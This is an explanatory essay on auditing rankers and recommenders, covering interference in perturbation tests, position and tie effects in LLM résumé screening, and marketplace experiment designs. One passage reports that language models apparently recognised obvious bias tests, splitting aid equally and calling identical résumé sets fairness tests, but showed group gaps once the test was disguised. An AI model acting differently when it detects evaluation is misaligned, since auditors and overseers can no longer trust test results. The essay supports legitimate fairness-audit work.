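# Auditing systems that rank and allocate: recommenders, search engines and AI agents

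## What is different about auditing a ranking?

A ranking system selects items from a large set and usually puts them in order. Search engines, social media feeds, product recommenders and software that shortlists job applicants all do this. They affect which products people buy and which applicants an employer meets, so researchers, journalists and regulators want to know whether these systems treat people badly.

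Auditors try to find that out from evidence. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field, defines an algorithm audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system "for potential problematic behavior". The system may include human judgement, as long as it also uses at least one algorithm. Auditors took their best-known method from studies of hiring, in which an employer decides about one application at a time. Rankings differ from that setting in ways that change what an auditor can measure.

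### Changing one fact about one case

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, some under African-American-sounding names and some under white-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 15 for applicants with African-American-sounding names.

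In a much larger version, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

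These experiments are the classic form of the perturbation test, in which the auditor changes one attribute of one case, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives an example of the counterfactual question an auditor might ask this way, which is whether the recommendation for a given individual would change if that person's race were different.

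The design carries over easily to software. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, act as the employer. Each prompt contained one job advertisement and one candidate, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history and differed only in name. Only pairs in which the candidates got different answers give information about the effect of the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

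That subtraction makes sense because each candidate has their own outcome. The model assesses each candidate separately, so a yes for one doesn't change the other's chances. This might not hold for human employers. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports on résumé audits from 2016 and 2017, in which the researchers sent four applications to each of 9,220 advertisements, and raises the worry that an employer's reply to one applicant might depend on who the other three were. Such dependence is a complication to check in a study of job applications, but it is built into a ranking, which places items relative to one another.

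### From candidates to clicks

A ranking system connects users, who want to find something, with the providers of the items it ranks, such as sellers, job applicants, publishers and musicians. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) points out that these roles can swap within one company. Employers are the providers when a site recommends vacancies to job-seekers, and the users when it recommends candidates to recruiters.

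The social network X offers an unusually detailed view of what happens in between, because the company published much of the code behind its For You feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version. (X released newer code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).) When a user opens the feed, the system first retrieves some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts that the user follows and partly from strangers. A model then estimates, for each post, the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The base score is a weighted sum of these:

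score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Further multipliers adjust the score. Under the default settings in the code, a reply from someone the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its score. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged for safety. The last stage combines the ordered posts with advertisements and displays the result.

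Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, runs its video feed through similar stages. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many candidates there earn high scores but never reach the user, because other candidates compete for the limited places. A provider's result therefore depends on both the item's own score and what else the system retrieved that time.

The value of a place in a ranking depends on how people read lists. People look at and click higher-placed items more, whatever the items are, a tendency called position bias. Some users start at the top and stop at the first item that satisfies them. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, warn that a small difference in estimated relevance can therefore become a large difference in attention. Much of a feed may get no attention at all. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only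 30 percent of the posts in their feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from the positions it gets, added up over lists. High exposure doesn't always benefit the item's provider. A job applicant gains little from ranking first once the employer has filled the vacancy, and an employer who discriminates may pass over the top candidate. Patro and colleagues therefore caution against treating position as a full measure of what a provider gains.

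Clicks then become training data. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the algorithm receives feedback on whether and how the user engaged with each post in the feed. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs shape the behaviour that it then learns from. Most of the records concern items that users saw, so the model has less data on other items. When Fan and colleagues compared predicted with actual clicks at Taobao, they found that the model overestimated clicks by 14.7 percent for categories of content that a user had not seen recently, and by 4.2 percent for other categories.

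Most outside auditors have only black-box access to this machinery, which means they can supply inputs and see outputs but cannot see code, data or logs. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes them as people who deal only with the public side of a platform, as regular users would. This access is nearly enough for a name test on a language model, since the auditor writes the whole prompt and can submit it again with one name changed. A feed also responds to the account's past activity and to other users' reactions. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) explains that nobody can run exactly the same experiment on it twice. Auditors also can't see which candidates the system considered but didn't show.

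Few auditors have had the chance to read a ranking system's code. Among the 176 studies in the systematic review *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), Bekavac and Mayer count one that inspected source code directly, and it dealt with mobile news applications. When they read X's code themselves, they ran into 13 dead ends, points where the running system depends on something X did not release. One example is the weights in the sum above, which the public code sets to zero by default, while the real values are kept elsewhere. An auditor can learn from the code that X predicts replies, but not how much a likely reply helps a post.

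### Three places where harm can lie

Common tests of algorithmic fairness assume that a system decides each case separately and makes all its decisions at once. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that rankings break both assumptions, because only one item can take first place and the same items are ranked repeatedly. Rankings are also personal. A borrower's risk score should not depend on which loan officer requests it, but a programmer and a snake specialist who search for "python" should get different results. An auditor can therefore look for harm in how a ranking treats competing items, how it treats them over time, and how it serves different users.

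Within one list, the issue is who ranks above whom. A homeowner with a burst pipe searches for a plumber and calls the first or second name. If the system has moved a plumber from second place to ninth because of a foreign-sounding surname, that plumber probably loses the job to a competitor who had no part in the change.

**Over many lists**, a small difference in score can become a large difference in total attention. Suppose a music service scores one singer at 0.51 and another at 0.50 for each of a thousand listeners, and always puts the higher score first. One of them has to come first, and the order hardly matters in any single playlist. But if 60 percent of listeners play the first song and 30 percent play the second, a thousand playlists give one singer 600 plays and the other 300, although their scores differ by only 2 percent. The service could even this out by alternating the two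 singers. An auditor who examined only one playlist could not tell whether it did.

The feedback loop can turn a small early difference into a lasting one. A new restaurant joins a delivery app with no orders or reviews, and the app lists it near the bottom. Few people scroll that far, so the app gathers little evidence that the food is good and the restaurant stays there, although nobody judged it worse than the restaurants above it. Patro and colleagues add that customers tend to choose what they see others choosing, which speeds up the process, and that a lack of early exposure can threaten small providers' survival.

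Users can also get caught in such a loop when they linger on one subject a few times and the system shows them more and more of it. The European Commission has made a finding about these "rabbit holes" on TikTok. Blame is hard to assign. Some people say that Twitter's users are too negative, and others say that its algorithm rewards negativity. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats both as partial descriptions of one process, in which users and the algorithm influence each other.

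### Stating the quantity sought

Because harm can occur in several places, an auditor must first state which quantity the audit is meant to measure. In a small example from film recommendation, *FunnelAudit* (2026) examines whether one of the system's several retrieval routes kept *Mary Poppins* off a top-ten list. Switching off that route alone left the film out, but switching it off after another change was already in place brought the film in. The answer could therefore defensibly be yes or no, depending on which comparison the auditor intends.

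The result of an audit also depends on which output it examines, even when nothing is ranked. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five older language models on the same 2,484 résumés in twelve versions, which varied names, pronouns and other signs of identity, including wording that people associate with men or with women. The researchers ran each model both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version got the higher average salary estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. The models' lists of suitable jobs for the same candidates showed only a slight tilt of men towards management, so an audit of those lists alone would have made the models look considerably more even-handed.

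Suppose a site ranks candidates when recruiters search for them, and an auditor suspects that it disadvantages women. The suspicion could be about an effect on one item, such as whether a candidate would rank higher if her profile carried a man's name. It could be about a group's share, such as how much of recruiters' total attention goes to women. It could be about one user's feed, such as what a recruiter sees after a month of clicking mostly on men. Or it could be about the whole population, such as how women's chances would change if the site changed its ranking rule for everyone.

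The answers can differ. If the ranking rule rewards unbroken employment, changing a name might not change anyone's rank, while women, who more often have gaps in their careers, still receive a small share of the attention. The auditor also can't calculate the effect on a population by scaling up a small effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a simulation of a post spreading through a social network, in which a 10 percent cut in the chance that a user would see the post left its reach almost unchanged, but a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold.

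The right method depends on the quantity being measured. To measure an effect on one item, auditors need an experiment that accounts for competition between items. To measure a group's share, they need to measure exposure over many lists. Fake accounts or data donated by volunteers can show what happens in one user's feed. Measuring an effect on the whole population requires a trial with real users, or a simulation if the effect builds up too slowly for a trial.

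## Why does a one-item perturbation test break down in a ranked list?

An auditor who changes one fact about one candidate makes an assumption about what that candidate's outcome depends on. Let wᵢ be 1 if the auditor changes candidate i, for instance by swapping the name on the résumé, and 0 otherwise. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the candidate gets an interview and 0 if not. The effect of the change is then

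Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

This expression has a definite value only if candidate i's outcome depends on candidate i's own treatment and nobody else's. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. In a ranking, the outcome depends on the treatment of everyone in the list:

Yᵢ = Yᵢ(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

The problem is interference, which occurs when treating one unit changes the outcomes of others. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens on a short-video platform. If a new algorithm raises the scores of some videos, they crowd out the rest, so a video's audience depends partly on which competing videos also got the new algorithm.

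A list of n candidates, each either changed or unchanged, has 2ⁿ possible versions, which is 16 for four candidates and more than a million for twenty. An auditor who changes one candidate at a time tests only the original list and n others, or 21 versions for twenty candidates. The remaining versions would add no information under SUTVA, which assumes that changing one candidate doesn't affect the outcomes of the others. But candidates in a ranking compete for positions, so the effect of changing one can be quite different depending on which others are also changed.

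### Four candidates and two interviews

Suppose a system scores four candidates and the employer interviews the top two. The auditor wants to know what two extra points would do.

| Who gets two extra points | A | B | C | D | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 82 | 78 | 77 | 60 | A and B |
| B | 82 | 80 | 77 | 60 | A and B |
| C | 82 | 78 | 79 | 60 | A and C |
| D | 82 | 78 | 77 | 62 | A and B |
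| B and C | 82 | 80 | 79 | 60 | A and B |
| All four | 84 | 80 | 79 | 62 | A and B |

When the auditor tested one candidate at a time, the system gave C and D the same two points, but only C's result changed because D was too far from the cutoff. The auditor can therefore learn little from D's unchanged result about how the system treats people like D. In C's test, B lost an interview although nothing about B had changed, and an auditor who recorded only C's result would miss this.

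Scaling up the result also goes wrong. One interview gained over four tests is an average of a quarter of an interview per candidate, which seems to predict one extra interview if everybody gets the points. There are only ever two interviews, however:

Y_A + Y_B + Y_C + Y_D = 2, whatever the treatments.

Giving all four candidates the points leaves the shortlist unchanged. The difference between changing everyone and changing no one is called the global treatment effect, and here it is zero for every candidate. Estimating it on a live platform takes a different kind of experiment.

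Testing C alone still gives a correct answer, though. Suppose the original scores already included a hidden two-point penalty on both B and C for attending a certain college. Restoring only C's points would get C an interview, but removing the penalty for both would not, because B would also get two points back. "Would C have been interviewed without the penalty?" therefore has two correct answers, depending on whether B is still penalized.

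A sharp cutoff makes the example easy to follow, but interference doesn't need one. Zhan and colleagues approximate the video platform's choice with a formula in which the probability of showing video k is

P(k) = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

where sₖ is the video's score. Every rival's score is in the denominator. Three videos with equal scores each have one chance in three. If a new rule doubles e^s for one of them, its chance rises to one in two and the others fall to one in four. If the rule does this for all three, each video is back to one in three.

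Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested language models as résumé screeners with a fixed number of places to fill. They gave each of five candidates two résumés, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model received all ten résumés in random order and had to shortlist exactly four. An unbiased model would, on average, choose two with human-written summaries. The researchers repeated this 30 times in each of 24 occupations. Résumés with the model's own summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with sales and accounting among those with the largest gaps.

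An applicant who learns of this might sensibly start using the employer's model. But machine-written summaries gain places only by displacing human-written ones. If all the applicants switched, four would still get through, and the advantage would be gone.

### Reading the whole list at once

In the four-candidate example, the scores stayed fixed and only the positions changed. But when a language model reads several résumés in one prompt, its judgement of each one can depend on what else the prompt contains and in what order.

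*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) uses a test with a known right answer. The researchers had a language model write a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, containing exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing up to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Fifteen domain experts compared a sample of pairs of these résumés, and about 80 percent of their judgements agreed with the intended order.

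Four language models judged the résumés through six interfaces: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. In the choice between two, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both of these models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first, so a weaker candidate in second place had the better chance. The researchers tested the ranking of four in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was still the most likely to win, but its chances fell as it moved from last place towards the top.

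Other models have the opposite bias. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, Du and Liu (2026) used data from a recruitment company, including records of which candidates the recruiters had approved. They put one approved candidate among 14 others and moved that candidate through all 15 places. A small model without extra training did well when the approved candidate came first and much worse when that candidate came later. A large commercial model, GLM-4-Plus, did better when the approved candidate was at either end of the list than in the middle.

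Du and Liu also found that an apparent preference for first place can be a preference for a label. They labelled the candidates A to O, in order. One model, which they had fine-tuned on lists, seemed to favour the first résumé, but this preference went away when they shuffled the letters, because the model had mostly been favouring the letter A. An auditor who shuffles the résumés but always labels the top one "A" could not tell the two effects apart.

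Since the direction of position bias varies from model to model, an auditor can't subtract a standard correction for it. The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders, or to randomise the order of longer lists. This keeps position from skewing comparisons between groups. If a model always picks the first of two résumés and the auditor shows each pair in both orders, white and Black names will win equally often, and the audit will correctly find no racial preference. But the order will still have decided every case, and an applicant who lost because of it has a fair complaint.

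This sort of reversal is common. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) covers a different task, in which four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries. When the models had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24 percent of pairs for the most consistent model and 53 percent for the least consistent. For longer lists, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) finds that reordering the candidates can change which of two items a model prefers. Equalizing the exposure each starting position receives does not necessarily fix this, so a system can look balanced on average and still rank items inconsistently.

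### Forced choices and easy ties

The answers a model is allowed to give matter as much as the order of the list. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a section of additional information, such as community work and interests, to suggest that the candidate was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine language models then made 41,717 paired comparisons.

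When the instructions forbade ties, the models chose the minority résumés about 39 times for every 100 times they chose the Anglo ones (a selection ratio of 0.39). In a real hiring process, that would look like severe discrimination. When the instructions allowed ties, the disparity disappeared, and seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of cases.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious and attribute it to the test's design. Under forced choice, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to prefer a résumé with an added section over the same résumé without one, whichever group the section indicated. A section that indicated no group was favored most.

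Whether "spurious" is the right word depends on how an employer uses the model. If the real system scores candidates separately or lets ties stand, no applicant faces the forced choice. But if two equal candidates compete for the last interview, something has to break the tie, and lopsided tie-breaking harms the people who lose, even if the model has no strong preference between them. An auditor should therefore test the format the employer uses, and add a version that allows ties to measure how strong the preference is.

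Ties can also make a model look fairer than it is. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests in a prompt were identical except for names signalling race, the median model split the money equally every time. Lukk then gave the claimants different stories, rotating the names so that each group appeared with each kind of story. Equal splits fell to 2 percent, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

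The models may have identified the obvious version as a test, or it may have resembled bias tests in their training data. Lukk also considers a more charitable explanation, that equal shares are the right answer to identical requests. This is hard to reconcile with the gaps that appeared once the comparison was less obvious.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rank four applications that were identical except for racially distinctive names, and the models tied them every time. As a control, they also tested sets in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models tied all of those too. So a tie between identical résumés isn't evidence that a model treats race specially. It may only show that the model detected the matching text. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described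 89 percent of the obvious sets as tests of fairness or bias.

### Does ranking change which traits count?

Models may weigh candidates differently alone and side by side, in which case an auditor can't rely on testing them one at a time to work out the ranking. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence of this difference. The researchers, who work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, built 10,800 artificial profiles by combining every value of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate and name. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile against 16 project descriptions on a ten-point scale. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, while a female or an Arabic name changed it by 0.002 points or less.

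The researchers then had the model rank random groups of three profiles. Matching skills became by far the most important attribute. Experience and platform reputation lost weight, while names and education gained some. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that a trait too minor to affect whether someone looks suitable can still help separate two similar candidates. The comparison is preliminary, and each attribute's weight is a share of the total, so names could have gained share partly because experience lost it. The comparison also doesn't measure how many places an applicant loses because of their name.

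Lukk also found that an effect can change direction when models rank requests instead of rating them. When the 14 models rated requests for aid one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places below white claimants. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 places below, which could be chance, and there was no effect for Black claimants.

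Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and fixed their main test before collecting the data. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the rankings, being first in the list moved candidates up 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any the researchers measured for race or gender. For hiring, a larger follow-up sample ruled out a ranking penalty as big as the one Lukk reported, but the data on lending and triage were too imprecise to do so.

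The two results may be compatible. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings, and they note that forcing models to put equal candidates in order might have caused part of the original reversal. When they ran Lukk's own materials on their five models, the effects went in the same directions as before, though neither was statistically clear. There is currently no good reason to expect that a model which favours a group in scoring will penalise it in ranking. The case against using one-item tests on rankings depends on the limited number of places, not on such reversals, so it would hold even if a model's judgements were perfectly consistent.

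### Where the simple test remains sound

Many systems score each item separately and then sort the scores. The one-item test remains valid for the scoring step, because the model's input doesn't include the competing items. This applies to the name tests that Gao and colleagues ran on language models, since they put only one candidate in each prompt.

Auditors can also detect more changes from scores than from yes-or-no decisions. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés, the average score out of 100 fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs with every model. The rate of yes answers fell for only two jobs with one model, and for 12 with the most responsive model. MiniMax-M3, for example, lowered its average score for a software engineer job from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time, so a test that recorded only its decisions would have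 missed the change.

The simple test can even lead to the full answer if candidates' scores don't depend on their rivals. An auditor can score each of 20 candidates with and without the change, which takes 40 scores. Picking one score per candidate and sorting them then reproduces the list for any of the roughly one million combinations of changed and unchanged candidates. The table of four candidates above needed only eight scores.

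Sorting the scores also shows whether a small bias matters. Chen and Xiao found that when models scored single résumés, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. If a candidate has 19 rivals whose scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90, an extra 0.13 points would lift the candidate past one of them about 6 percent of the time (19 × 0.13 / 40). An extra two points would lift the candidate past about one rival on average. But if the rivals are exact copies of the candidate, even 0.13 points would lift the candidate above all of them. This is one reason tests on identical résumés can make a tiny preference look large.

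The safety of scoring depends partly on the details of the prompt. In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, a weighted sum of the candidate's attributes explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, but that result comes from one model and highly regular profiles. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that scoring against a written rubric also has order effects. Even for the model with the least such bias, the top-ranked answer changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases between a fixed order and a balanced one. Scores from different models also aren't interchangeable. Roy and colleagues found the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions. These cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 60 would mean yes for one model and no for another.

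### Making the list the unit of the test

When a system compares candidates directly, or when the auditor wants to know who gets the places, the auditor has to treat the whole list as one unit. The auditor creates many lists, randomly chooses which candidates in each receive the changed attribute, and compares the complete results.

The rivals should differ from one another, as real applicants do. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, each prompt contained four applications of different quality under names from four racial groups. Because the applications differed as well as the names, no single prompt looked like a test of race. Across all the prompts, each group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so the researchers could separate the effect of race from those of quality and position by analysing the prompts together.

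This balance is easy to lose. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for part of their sample, the gap between Black and white candidates seemed to change by 0.32. They then noticed that the two groups in that part of the sample had received different applications. Comparing the groups on the same applications reduced the change to 0.01.

Auditors can plant a known bias to check whether such a design would detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings and measured them as if they were real. A planted gap of 0.50 places was measured as 0.48. A gap of 0.10 was measured as 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. A finding of "no bias" from this design therefore rules out only a large bias, and an auditor who reports it should state how large an effect the test could have missed.

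If the model can declare ties, a pair shown in both orders has four possible results, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* sets out how to count them. The model may choose the same winner twice, declare a tie twice, reverse its choice, or declare a tie in only one order. If these happen 50, 20, 20 and 10 times in 100 pairs, the model is consistent in 70 pairs and inconsistent in 30. Reporting only the 50 clear wins would hide the 20 consistent ties and the 30 pairs in which the result depended on order.

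Finally, the auditor should report who lost a place as well as who gained one. In the four-candidate example, C took B's interview place. If B and C are both women, the two points changed which woman got the interview but not women's share of the interviews. If C is a woman and B is a man, the same two points moved an interview from a man to a woman. The test on C gives the same result in both cases, so the auditor can tell them apart only by recording that B was displaced.

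## How can an experiment be run when ranked items compete for the same places?

When a language model shortlists résumés, an auditor can write the whole list, run the model once with every candidate changed and once with none changed, and compare the two shortlists. A live platform doesn't allow this, because its whole market can't run under both a new ranking rule and the old one in the same week. An experimenter therefore has to estimate the difference between the market under the new rule and the market under the old one, which is called the global treatment effect (GTE).

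The outcome might be bookings, likes or interviews, summed over all items. An auditor will often want the figure for one group of providers, such as women, whose share can change even when the overall total is fixed. Zhan and colleagues note that the same calculation works for a subgroup if the sum includes only that subgroup's items.

The obvious experiment applies the new rule to a random half of the items and compares the two halves. In the earlier example of three equally scored videos, this comparison would make the new rule appear to double a video's audience, although the GTE is zero. The error arises because one half can take viewers from the other. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, even though it makes the halves alike at the start.

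### The Weixin Channels experiment

Zhan and colleagues measured the size of this error on Weixin Channels, the short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. When a viewer reaches a promotional slot, an algorithm picks one video from those whose creators have paid for exposure. Tencent, which runs the app, had a new algorithm for choosing the video.

From May 27 to June 3, 2024, the researchers randomly divided viewers and creators into three markets of equal size, with about a million videos in total. Viewers could see only videos from their own market. In the first market, a random half of the creators got the new algorithm, as in an ordinary trial. The second market ran entirely on the new algorithm and the third entirely on the old one. Treated and untreated videos never competed in those last two markets, so the researchers used the difference between the two markets as a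 benchmark for the true effect.

In the first market, half of the videos were treated, but they received 56 percent of the exposures. Suppose every viewer liked one promoted video in ten. Out of 1,000 exposures, treated videos would receive 56 likes and untreated ones 44, so the new algorithm would look 27 percent better even though viewers liked both kinds equally. An analyst can remove this exposure bias by dividing the likes by the number of exposures instead of the number of videos.

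That doesn't remove the second problem, viewer selection bias. The new algorithm also showed its videos to different people. On four characteristics that strongly predict engagement, the audiences of treated and untreated videos differed by 7 to 9 percent. If an algorithm shows its videos mostly to people who like almost everything, those videos will collect more likes per exposure without being better matched to their viewers.

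The researchers tracked three yes-or-no measures of engagement, whose definitions they had to keep confidential. On the first, the new algorithm significantly reduced engagement in the sealed markets, but the ordinary trial showed a significant increase, whichever way the researchers made the split. On the second, the sealed markets showed no detectable effect, while the ordinary trial again showed a significant increase. On the third, both designs showed that the algorithm helped. A company that relied on the ordinary trial could have launched a worse algorithm, and an auditor who relied on it would have had no reason to object.

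The benchmark also has a weakness, because each sealed market was only a third the size of the real one. Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, object that showing each user only one group of items misrepresents normal use so badly that no valid conclusion can follow. This seems too strong for Weixin, where each market still had over 300,000 videos. The objection would be fair in a much smaller market, such as a town with nine plumbers where each resident could find only three.

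Sealed markets are also hard to use for every experiment. Platforms run hundreds of experiments at once, and splitting the market again for each would leave tiny samples. Sealed markets also give viewers less relevant videos and require engineers to maintain several versions of the platform. Zhan and colleagues therefore used them mainly to check a less demanding method.

### Correcting an ordinary trial with a model

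The less demanding method uses only data from the ordinary trial. The researchers predict what would have happened if every video competing for a slot had received the new algorithm, and what would have happened if none had. Actual slots of either kind are too rare to compare directly, because the researchers counted 15 serious candidates for each slot. The chance that all 15 were treated is 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768.

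The first step is to model the algorithm's choice. Each candidate video k gets a score for the viewer in question:

score = s₀ + w × s₁

Here s₀ is the video's score under the old algorithm, s₁ is what the new algorithm adds, and w is 1 if the video is treated and 0 if not. A neural network estimates s₀ and s₁ for each viewer-video pair. The researchers tune it until the scores, converted to probabilities, are high for the videos the platform showed. The fitted model scored 0.97 at telling shown videos from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

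A second model predicts z, the viewer's response to each video if it appears. The researchers can then calculate the effect for one slot by setting w to 1 for all 15 candidates, setting it to 0 for all 15, and taking the difference:

effect = Σₖ zₖ × [Pₖ(all treated) − Pₖ(none treated)]

where Pₖ is the chance that video k fills the slot. Averaging over all slots gives a first estimate of the GTE.

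The last step corrects for errors in both models. For each slot, the researchers compare the models' predictions with what happened, work out how much an error of that kind would shift the final answer, and subtract that shift. The correction works because they know exactly how the experiment assigned treatments. It can make up for moderate errors in the models but not large ones.

The corrected estimates agreed with the sealed markets on all three measures, including the one where the ordinary comparison had the wrong sign. This is encouraging, but it is one experiment with three outcomes. The method also assumes that a video's score doesn't depend on which rivals are treated. That is reasonable for a system that scores items separately, but not for a language model that reads the whole list at once. Zhan and colleagues designed the method for the late stages of ranking, where few candidates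 remain, and for short-run effects, so it can't be used to predict whether creators who lose exposure will eventually stop posting.

### Randomising both sides of the market

Other designs reduce the competition between treated and untreated items in the experiment itself. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) considers a lodging site testing a badge on certain listings. If the site randomises listings, every traveller sees some with badges and some without, and the badges draw bookings away from the rest. If it randomises travellers, half of them see all the badges and half see none. Travellers then no longer choose between listings with and without the badge because of the experiment, but one who books the last room still makes it unavailable to the other group.

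Whether to randomise travellers or listings depends on which are scarcer. In the model that Johari and colleagues analyse, randomising travellers gives the right answer when listings are very plentiful, and randomising listings gives the right answer when they are very scarce. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) shows that in very unbalanced markets there is little advantage in the larger sample that sometimes leads experimenters to randomise the more numerous side. With 100 travellers and 10,000 listings there can be at most 100 bookings, so at least 9,900 listings will have none. Under fairly mild conditions, randomising the scarcer side gives less bias, and statistical noise of the same order or lower.

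For the many markets that are closer to balance, Johari and colleagues propose randomising both travellers and listings, so that the badge appears only when a treated traveller looks at a treated listing. This leaves three kinds of traveller-listing pairs without a badge. According to *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2024), random assignment makes the three kinds comparable at the start, but spillovers can make them differ later. For example, if treated travellers book untreated listings less often than untreated travellers do, the badges are probably pulling bookings away from those listings.

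The simplest estimate from this design compares the badged pairs with all the others. Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, prove that this comparison overstates small effects in a simplified market. Their estimator compares pairs in which both sides are treated with pairs in which neither is, and uses the mixed pairs to correct for competition. It understates small effects in the same market. An auditor could use the two estimates as rough upper and lower limits if the real market resembled the model.

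Analyses of two-sided designs often assume "local interference". *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) defines this to mean that the result for a buyer and a seller can depend on their own treatment and on what fraction of the other sellers and buyers are treated, but not on which ones. This assumption is doubtful in a ranking, where a treated rival one place below an item matters far more than one forty places below. Wang and Ba also consider these designs unsuitable for testing a ranking rule, because it orders a whole list and can't be switched on or off for each pair separately, as a badge can.

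### Merging two rankings

Wang and Ba, who work at LinkedIn, prefer a design that keeps all the items in one list. For each user, the system produces two complete rankings, one applying the old rule to every item and the other applying the new rule. Each item then takes its position from the ranking that uses its own group's rule.

Suppose the old rule ranks four sellers A, B, C, D and the new rule ranks them C, B, A, D. The experimenter assigns A and C to the old rule, which puts them first and third, and B and D to the new rule, which puts them second and fourth. Each seller gets the place it would have if its assigned rule ranked the whole site, so comparing the two groups gives a fair estimate of the effect of a full launch.

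A conflict arises when two items are assigned the same place. If the new rule had ranked the sellers B, A, D, C instead, A and B would both be assigned first place, C and D would both be assigned third, and nobody would be assigned second or fourth. Facebook Marketplace avoided most such conflicts by putting only about 1 percent of sellers in the experiment, but few platforms have enough traffic to learn much from so small a sample.

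A later method includes more sellers and settles clashes over the same place by coin toss. Wang and Ba show that this can bias the result. If 5 percent of sellers get the new rule and 95 percent the old one, almost every treated seller near the top will clash with an untreated one and lose half the time, while most untreated sellers face no clash. The new rule then looks worse than it is. Wang and Ba correct for this by giving the smaller group a better chance of winning each clash.

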